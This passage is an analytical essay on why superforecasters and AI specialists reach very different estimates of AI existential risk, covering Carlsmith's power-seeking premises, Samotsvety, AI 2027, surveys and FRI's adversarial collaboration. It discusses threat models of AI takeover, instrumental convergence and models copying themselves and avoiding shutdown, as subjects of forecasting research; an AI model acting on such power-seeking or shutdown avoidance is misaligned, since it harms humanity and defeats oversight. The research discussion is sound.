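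*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls models conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for a disaster to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. It lists Carlsmith's six premises as a conjunctive example and Soares (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, as a disjunctive one. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that many separate things need to go right for humanity to survive, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He concedes that success at some of these things can make up for failure at others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make coordination between countries unnecessary.

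A reply called *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues the opposite about any single AI project. It says at least four things have to happen before a project causes doom, including that the system has incentives to take over and that people let it reach the outside world. Since none of these is close to certain, the risk from one project is fairly low. Both writers could be partly right. If each project had a 0.8% chance of causing extinction, fifty independent projects would carry a total risk of about 33%.

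Both estimates also depend on how closely the steps are connected. If each chain's four steps always succeed or fail together, the forecaster's estimate of extinction becomes 30% and the specialist's becomes 20%, which makes the forecaster the more worried of the two.

People may acquire their default way of reasoning from everyday experience at work. Forecasters answer many questions on which little happens unless several things change at once, while software engineers see one faulty line bring down a whole program. Each default makes sense where people learned it, and they could hold either without wanting to protect anyone's standing. Finding out which one suits AI requires studying whether people could notice and repair a failure before it spread.

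### Who becomes a risk expert

The groups could also differ because of who joins them. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, studied whether faster science would make engineered pandemics more likely, and had to choose between the two sets of XPT forecasts. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. He preferred the superforecasters' forecasts, partly because people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes seem more likely to study them and become experts. He saw no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would be drawn to forecasting tournaments or do well in them. Tournaments also correct forecasters who are generally too optimistic, while experts may never learn that they were too pessimistic.

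Selection can make a field too worried even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and that a third of students estimate it at 1%, a third at 5% and a third at 9%. The students are right on average, but if only the last third go into AI safety, the field's average will be 9%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less, and a safety researcher could likewise lower her estimate a little because people who were less worried never applied.

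As evidence of general pessimism, Clancy notes that the third of XPT participants most concerned about AI also gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. This complicates the earlier finding that superforecasters and specialists agreed about extinction from natural causes. The difference appears when participants are grouped by their concern about AI rather than by profession, which suggests temperament plays some part.

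He also cites a 2014 project in which specialists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and apparently there was one. That is very weak evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic, because if attacks occur independently and 2.75 is the right average, the chance of seeing one or none is about 24%.

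The claim about feedback is also incomplete, because tournaments correct optimism about elections much faster than optimism about rare disasters. If the status quo usually holds on tournament questions, the people who do best may be those who expect it to hold.

Some people may also enter a field because they noticed a danger that others had missed. Clancy accepts that experts may start with this advantage, but notes that his figures were collected after the groups had exchanged arguments. He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right, though he was writing about biology and says he lacks the expertise to judge the participants' arguments himself.

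If selection explains the gap, people should already be worried when they enter AI safety. If professional identity explains it, they should become harder to persuade as they gain colleagues and a reputation. Researchers could interview students before they choose a career and again several years later to see which happens.

### When experience earns trust

None of this shows whose judgement deserves more weight. A test that favours neither group comes from Kahneman's attempt to settle a dispute with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the intuition of experienced professionals. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and found that it worked. Other research in his tradition found that nurses caring for newborn babies spotted dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman, by contrast, had assessed candidates for officer training in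 the Israeli army as a young man and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, were surprised to find that they agreed about most of this. Intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities, which in practice means seeing many cases with quick, clear feedback. How confident someone feels about an intuition doesn't show whether it is reliable. Collins, in *Expertise*, gives chess as an example of a regular environment and the stock market as an irregular one.

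Kahneman and Klein wrote that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic rules failing, and each had colleagues who encouraged him. Something like professional identity remained, but it did not stop them from agreeing. It probably helped that they could look up what had happened to the babies and the officer candidates.

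The same conditions give different answers for different judgements about AI:

| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | When does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer predicts whether a change will improve a model | Often | Hours to weeks |
| A safety researcher predicts how a model will behave in a test | Partly | Days |
| A superforecaster predicts an election | Partly | Months |
| Anyone predicts whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 | Unknown | Too late to learn from |

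An engineer may have a real feel for neural networks, and a superforecaster for probabilities, but neither has practised on the last question. Explicit calculations also depend on kinds of judgement that nobody has had feedback on, such as a forecaster's choice of reference class for AI or Carlsmith's estimate that one of his premises was 40% likely. On shorter-term questions, such as how well next year's models will do on a given test, both groups can find out within months whether they were right.

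## Whether people's methods match their professional labels

A person's profession is a fairly poor guide to how they reason about AI risk. Some forecasters with excellent records have taken seriously arguments about how AI systems work and given high estimates of the risk, while some computer scientists argue from the history of technology that AI will change the world slowly. The simplest identity explanation is that superforecasters defend base rates and AI specialists defend mechanistic arguments because those are their professions' methods. These examples weaken that explanation, because it requires most members of each profession to share a method.

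### What people mean by "outside view"

Part of the difficulty is that "outside view" now has several meanings. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, listed everything he had heard people call an outside view. Besides counting similar cases, people used the term for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, trusting the majority, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Two years earlier he had summarised the research on superforecasting and urged people to use the outside view far more, so he was a specialist who had already taken the method seriously.

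His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included detailed causal models and professional experience, but also trusting a few people one respects. Trend extrapolation was on both lists. People called it an outside view when they simply extended a trend, and an inside view when they also argued that it was the right trend to extend.

AI specialists often forecast by extrapolating from trends. An engineer planning a large training run may first train several small models, plot their errors against the computing power they used, and extend the curve to predict how the large one will do. She is forecasting from how similar systems turned out, whether or not she calls that an outside view. Conversely, a superforecaster who says that extinction by AI is unlikely "on the outside view" may not have counted any similar cases. Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people give intuitions described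 as outside views the credibility that reference classes earned in experiments.

He recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view." One reader replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy," and nobody proposes giving those up. Another reader still found the terms useful, because people use outside-view methods to look for patterns and inside-view methods to look for mechanisms. That distinction seems right, and it is the one that matters for the identity explanation, but most people who forecast AI risk use some of both kinds of method.

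In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the written explanations from the XPT contained no quantitative models and were mostly speculation. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Both are causal stories, although one suggests danger and the other safety. Narayanan and Kapoor did not give the writers' professions, so their description does not show whether superforecasters told fewer such stories than specialists.

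A person's estimate doesn't reveal their method either, since a forecaster could use only base rates and still be very worried. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) combined reference classes in different ways and put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His estimates of the chance that AI would control the resources humans control today were higher, between 5% and 60%.

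### Forecasters who gave high estimates

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters with strong records, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave about 2% for an AI catastrophe by the same date. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill anyone and Samotsvety assumed that no earlier catastrophe would stop advanced AI from being built, but the group was still clearly much more worried than the median superforecaster.

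Its forecasters knew the mechanistic case well. Most had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Eli Lifland, one of the founders, had expected a lot of scepticism.

Lifland worried that the group might share a bias, because some members had joined through social connections and several were closely involved in effective altruism. He therefore calculated separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged in it before they joined:

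| Question | All 11 | The 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| AI transforms the world by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

(The group figures leave out the highest and lowest forecasts and take the geometric mean of the remaining odds.)

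The five thought AI was slightly more likely to transform the world than the full group did, but only about half as likely to take it over (14% against 25%). Since the 25% includes their forecasts, the other six were presumably well above it. In this group, then, people closer to effective altruism worried more about what powerful AI would do, but did not have higher expectations of how powerful it would become. The sample is tiny, but even the five's 14% is hard to explain if forecasting skill by itself leads people to low estimates.

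Samotsvety's forecasts do not show that good forecasters who study the arguments will generally end up worried. The founders invited people partly because they made sensible comments, and people easily find comments sensible when they agree with them. The group also published no reasons for its forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relied on Carlsmith's argument and how much on trends or reference classes. About five members had some expertise in AI and a few were superforecasters, so the group is hard to classify as either superforecasters or AI specialists.

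### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

Forecasts on Carlsmith's six premises are better evidence of how superforecasters treat a mechanistic argument. With funding from Open Philanthropy, Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his report and, as he had done, give a probability for each premise conditional on the earlier ones being true. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

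| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that could seek power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
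| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying these gives

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 = 42%

compared with his 21%. But they were far more optimistic about the rest. Their last three probabilities multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Someone who took the superforecasters' figures for the first half of the argument and Carlsmith's for the second would put the risk at about 10%, twice his original estimate.

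The third premise depends most directly on how engineers train AI systems. If superforecasters rejected mechanistic arguments out of professional loyalty, they would probably have rated this premise unlikely, but they gave it 58%. They disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether dangerous systems would do enormous damage and whether people could contain it. Their confidence that people would cope may be a status-quo prior, but the large gap appears only in the later premises, which concern society rather than machines. However, a forecaster who already expects a low final probability can rate the early premises as likely and still reach that result by rating the later ones as unlikely.

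The last premise is partly about ethics. A person might think that a future run by AI systems could still be a good one, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to superforecasters on that. It explains only part of the gap, though. With his 95% in place of their 40%, the product of the superforecasters' medians rises from about 0.2% to 0.5%. (Their direct answer for all six premises was 1%, because medians taken from many people do not have to multiply to the median of their overall answers.)

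Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk only somewhat, because the written reviews had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. But he accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more so. He described the result as outside-view evidence, as he did the fact that investors and academic economists did not seem to expect explosive growth from AI. He also suggested that successful forecasters may be best at weighing considerations, a skill that is hard to see in their written arguments.

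Good Judgment's records listed some of the reviewers as both superforecasters and AI experts. The identity explanation does not predict which group's method these reviewers will use, since they could be loyal to either.

### Computer scientists who argue from history

Narayanan and Kapoor build and study AI systems, but their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues largely from the history of other technologies, a method associated with superforecasters. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Competition once led mine owners, meatpackers and steamboat companies to neglect safety, until regulation made neglect expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can also make neglect expensive for companies that use AI.

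They also explain why they expect the history to repeat itself. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned the game in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because practice on real roads can kill people and each round of testing can only be a little larger than the last. Hospitals had a similar problem with a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the infection yet.

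This is both an inside and an outside view, but its mechanisms are in hospitals, companies and regulators as much as in neural networks. In a later post on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. Most observers had not foreseen the harm some chatbot companions would do, and the wave of AI election manipulation that many had predicted had not arrived.

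Narayanan and Kapoor can, without contradiction, use history to forecast how fast AI will spread while doubting that we can learn much from it about losing control of AI. They gave no probability of catastrophe. But for their forecast to reassure a reader about losing control, the reader must also believe that AI can do serious harm only once it is widely used, and no list of past technologies can establish that.

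The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the same month as their essay. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research, which greatly speeds up progress and soon leads to machines far more capable than people. Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Lifland was a co-author. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* noted that Lifland was tenth on a leaderboard of Metaculus, a forecasting website. He was also a specialist of sorts, having done research on making AI systems more robust. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They followed existing trends in AI and added a mechanism for why progress would speed up.

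Going by their labels, the forecaster should have argued from the history of technology and the computer scientists from the prospect of self-improving AI. The two teams also debated in public. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly.

In July 2025 members of both teams attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in Asterisk that November, lists what they agreed on. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything the best humans can, and thought such AI would probably not arrive before 2029. They would not be very surprised if AI systems still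 sometimes failed to book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for AI that matches the best humans, between two and four years later than their medians when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if such AI came into use within a decade, their own view would have failed. The teams still disagreed about whether AI can become that capable inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it needs slow feedback from the real world, while the *AI 2027* team thinks that automating AI research will get round most of that. Both positions are causal claims about how AI learns, so the remaining dispute is about a mechanism. The teams had started from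 different kinds of evidence but made similar forecasts for the next few years, so a difference in method need not produce a dispute.

### How much AI specialists differ from one another

The two professions' estimates in the XPT overlap a good deal, which the medians alone don't show. According to figures that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, a quarter of the AI specialists put extinction by AI at 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Another quarter gave 12% or more. Only about a quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, while at least half of the specialists gave 3% or more. Estimates of 1% or more were therefore at least twice as common among specialists. If a forecaster who gave such an estimate had been picked from a pool with equal numbers of each profession, a guess that they were a specialist would be right about two times in three.

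Larger samples of AI researchers vary just as much. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The median chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The question covers more than extinction, so the median is not directly comparable with the XPT specialists' 3%.

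*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the previous survey, from 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, based on 1,321 answers. People who came to the Harvard event were much more worried, giving a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly different version of the question before it began. The organisers attributed much of the difference to who chose to attend, and self-selection could also affect surveys of researchers.

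Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. If those who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51 to 49 split among respondents would be 25.5 to 49 among everyone invited, and about 34% of researchers would hold that view instead of 51%. The bias could equally run the other way. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Interviews with lab employees do not fill that gap. Palisade Research published twelve in 2026, with extinction estimates including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, and at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. But as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* notes, Palisade recruited through its own contacts, and safety staff were over-represented.

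The AI Impacts survey also suggests that many researchers have no settled method for long-range questions. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The definitions differ, but hardly enough to justify a 56-year gap. Lifland gave surveys of AI experts little weight because he thought most experts did not see forecasting very powerful AI as part of their job.

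Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to measuring how specialists reason. Field asked 111 AI experts about common arguments for and against AI safety work, and whether they knew the field's main concepts. Their answers fell into two clusters, one from experts who saw AI as a tool that people can control and one from experts who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a concept that Carlsmith's argument relies on. Familiarity with such concepts was lowest among the least concerned experts.

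If four in five experts have never heard of instrumental convergence, most of them are probably not relying on Carlsmith's kind of argument, whatever they think of the risk, though someone could work out the idea without knowing the name. The mechanistic case for catastrophe is much more common among AI safety researchers than among people who work on AI in general.

### What best predicts a person's method

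Involvement in the AI safety community seems to be a better predictor than profession of whether someone reasons from arguments about AI systems' goals. This fits Field's result and the example of Samotsvety, whose members had studied Carlsmith's report together. If loyalty influences this reasoning, it is therefore more likely to be loyalty to that community than to the job of building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the forecasting world overlaps heavily with effective altruism, so the same loyalty could affect forecasters too.

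A person's prior view of AI may predict their method as well as their community does, and these samples cannot separate the two. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Nobody asked Field's experts or Samotsvety's members what they believed before they encountered the arguments. FRI's 2023 collaboration cannot separate prior views from community either, because it recruited people for their views and most of its sceptics were superforecasters.

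The surveys recorded what people concluded and which concepts they knew, but not how they reached their conclusions. A 10% estimate could come from a reference class, a chain of premises or a guess. The XPT's five million words of explanation are a better source on method. Readers who did not know the participants' professions or estimates could mark each argument as a past case, a trend or a causal claim. Researchers could then compare how well profession, community and estimate each predict the kind of argument a person uses.

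## What happened when the groups examined each other's reasoning

In the spring of 2023, FRI paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend two months examining each other's reasoning. By the end they could state each other's main arguments, but their forecasts were still far apart. When FRI asked what would change their minds, members of each group expected to learn more if experts on their own side changed position than if the other side's experts did. That could reflect group loyalty or a reasonable view of whose judgement is reliable.

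### How the collaboration worked

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk, and others that the specialists had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test these explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify exactly where they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer.

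According to Rosenberg and colleagues, FRI chose eleven sceptics who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for good written explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts from the tournament. To find eleven concerned participants, FRI began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Several of the people it chose also had strong public records on short-range forecasts.

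FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is not an estimate of the gap between their professions. The referrals may matter too, because FRI wanted people who could present the case for concern clearly, and someone known for presenting a case well may be more committed to it than the average specialist.

Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

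The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because FRI gave the sceptics extra work. It asked them to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and held three question-and-answer sessions for them with experts on AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for AI risk would persuade forecasters than of whether the evidence for base rates would persuade specialists.

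The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's, which includes outcomes in which people survive in large numbers but lose all their power.

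### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics' range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group's range | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians fell by about 20%, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and almost all of the change came from the concerned group.

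Odds give a less encouraging picture. The concerned group's median went from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 4, so its odds fell by a quarter. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth. At the start, the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics', and at the end they were still 208 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the gap shrank by

1 − ln 208 / ln 333 = 8%

At that rate, the two groups would need about a dozen such projects to agree. The logarithmic figure measures persuasion better because evidence multiplies a person's odds, as in the earlier example of two people starting at 0.1% and 25%.

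Even 8% may overstate the effect of the arguments. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the response of policymakers and the public as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another of the three went from 25% to 20%, the same change as in the group's median. The median of a group of eleven is one person's forecast, so that response could account for much of the fall.

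Of the other three, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe as FRI defined it, and one gave no reason. The last became less worried on learning more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, a base rate that was less alarming than the participant had expected. This is small but direct evidence against the idea that worried specialists reject base rates out of loyalty to their own method. However, the concerned group had itself proposed other species as a reference class, and it is easier to accept a base rate from a class one already likes than from one chosen by a sceptic.

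Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth increase only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose but their mean fell, so measured by the mean they moved slightly away from the concerned group.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group expected fast progress and thought it was very hard to make AI systems pursue what people intend (the alignment problem). One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, wrote his answer as an opponent complaining that the sceptics were smug and had no convincing reply to instrumental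 convergence.

The two groups' accounts did not fully match. The sceptics often named precaution, the idea that people should guard against a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, as one of the best arguments for concern. The concerned participants made much less of it, perhaps because someone who puts the risk at 25% does not need that argument. The sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to cause extinction, but this is not among the main themes that Rosenberg and colleagues drew from the concerned group's summaries.

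Summarising an argument is also a fairly easy test, because a person can repeat its steps without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants did complain that the other side misunderstood them, but seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and only four people in all were dissatisfied. Ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

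### What they disagreed about

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely alongside machines more intelligent than itself.

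Participants explained how they had come to trust one kind of reasoning more than the other. Gus, a sceptic, said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very suspicious of them. Blake said reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. On the other side, Wesley told Blake that reference classes were less useful in this field than in most forecasting, so he argued about AI directly. He also thought nobody should start out extremely confident, because different reference classes give such different starting points.

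Gus's remark fits both explanations of the discounting. His distrust of thought experiments may have become part of how he sees himself, or he may have seen many of them produce nothing useful. He formed the view before anyone asked him about AI, which suggests that he did not invent it to protect his forecast.

Teshi, a participant in the concerned group, called the sceptics' chain of steps described earlier "default success" and the concerned group's "default failure". When FRI asked the sceptics for their main disagreement with the other group, three cited the long chain of events that extinction would require.

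The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outdo people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They were also fairly close on whether AI would eventually do great harm. FRI asked about a set of very bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being:

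| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because medians taken from several people do not have to add up.)

The concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics expected this in 2450, though three of the eleven thought it would probably never happen. They attributed the delay to the long tail of tasks and the need for physical abilities mentioned earlier. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

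This looks more like a status-quo prior about the speed of change than loyalty to the conclusion that AI is safe, because people defending that conclusion would be unlikely to volunteer a 30% chance of disaster. One sceptic said that even a 1% risk of extinction was high.

The sceptics also discounted some dangers far more than others:

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
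|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a collapse in well-being | 4% | 2% |

The concerned group's estimate was 600 times the sceptics' for extinction that AI causes intentionally, and about 17 times for extinction that people cause with AI. The sceptics were more worried about a collapse in well-being through misuse. The gap is widest where a forecast depends on arguments about what goals an AI system would have, and it reverses where people can judge the danger from the long history of human misuse of technology. So the sceptics seem to have discounted a particular kind of argument rather than everything worried specialists believe.

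### How FRI measured what would change their minds

Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each. Participants also spent about an hour on each of four questions. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what chance they would give to catastrophe if it was.

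From these answers FRI calculated the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A concerned participant called Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. One question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley thought this had a 20% chance of happening and would then go down to 15%. If it did not happen, Riley would have to go up to 33.75%, because the two possibilities must average out to today's forecast:

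0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 33.75% = 30%

The next step is to measure how uncertain Riley is before and after learning the answer. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a forecast p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 for a forecast of 50% and 0 for complete certainty. Riley's forecast of 30% has an entropy of 0.881, while 15% has 0.610 and 33.75% has 0.922. On average, Riley's uncertainty after learning the answer would be

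0.2 × 0.610 + 0.8 × 0.922 = 0.860

The question therefore removes about 0.021 of the original 0.881 of uncertainty. Knowing whether the catastrophe happens would remove all of it, so Riley's score is 2.4% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum makes the groups comparable, because a sceptic who starts at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove.

### Whose change of mind would count

Riley's score was also the median for the concerned group, and the highest that group gave to any question due to resolve by 2030. A question about very fast economic growth by 2070 scored higher. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%.

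| Change of mind by 2030 | Sceptics' median score | Concerned group's median score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median rises to at least 5% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0% | 2.43% |

Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all, whatever the answer.

Group loyalty could explain these scores. A superforecaster who raises her estimate alone may look gullible, but she can safely raise it once other superforecasters have raised theirs. The sceptics' second most informative question also fits this explanation, since it was about whether a panel of top superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of causing human extinction.

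But someone with no standing to protect could reasonably give the same scores. If people whose reasoning she trusts change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince her too, while people whose reasoning she thinks is faulty may have changed theirs for another faulty reason. Gus explained his answer in roughly this way. He said alignment researchers thought so differently from him that a change in their views was not by itself a reason to change his, and that his response would depend on why they had changed. Rosenberg and colleagues considered trust in sources the more likely explanation, but could not separate it from social pressure and left that for future work.

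The sizes of the expected changes hint that concerned participants would treat a change of mind among alignment researchers as a sign that something important had gone right, such as a breakthrough in alignment, rather than just keep in step with them. If the researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, whereas keeping in step would mean a fall to about 12.5%. The evidence is weak because the question would also count researchers who had lowered their estimates by much more than half. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, which is roughly in step with the superforecasters and fits either explanation.

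The comparison has a further problem because, in the questions, each group's own experts move towards the other side, while the other side's experts move towards the group. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% learns that alignment researchers have gone from 20% to 10%. Their estimate is now closer to hers but still a hundred times as high, so she has no obvious reason to lower her own, however much she respects them. The sceptics' score of 0% therefore does not measure distrust.

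A fairer test would also have participants say what they would do if alignment researchers became much more worried and superforecasters much less. If the sceptics followed superforecasters and ignored alignment researchers whichever way each group's views moved, that would show that they trusted only the superforecasters, but not whether they had good reason to.

Both questions were also among those that participants answered in about ten minutes, and more thought can change such answers a great deal. FRI asked a quick and a longer version of a question about one event, in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people on two occasions by 2030. The median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe, given that event, at 37% after ten minutes, but at 17% after about an hour on the slightly different longer version. The event had first raised their concern and then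 slightly lowered it. People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants often did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, yet political interest in AI changed three of their forecasts during the project.

### Evidence that both groups would accept

One question did more than the others to bring the groups together. FRI asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI models could be dangerous. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

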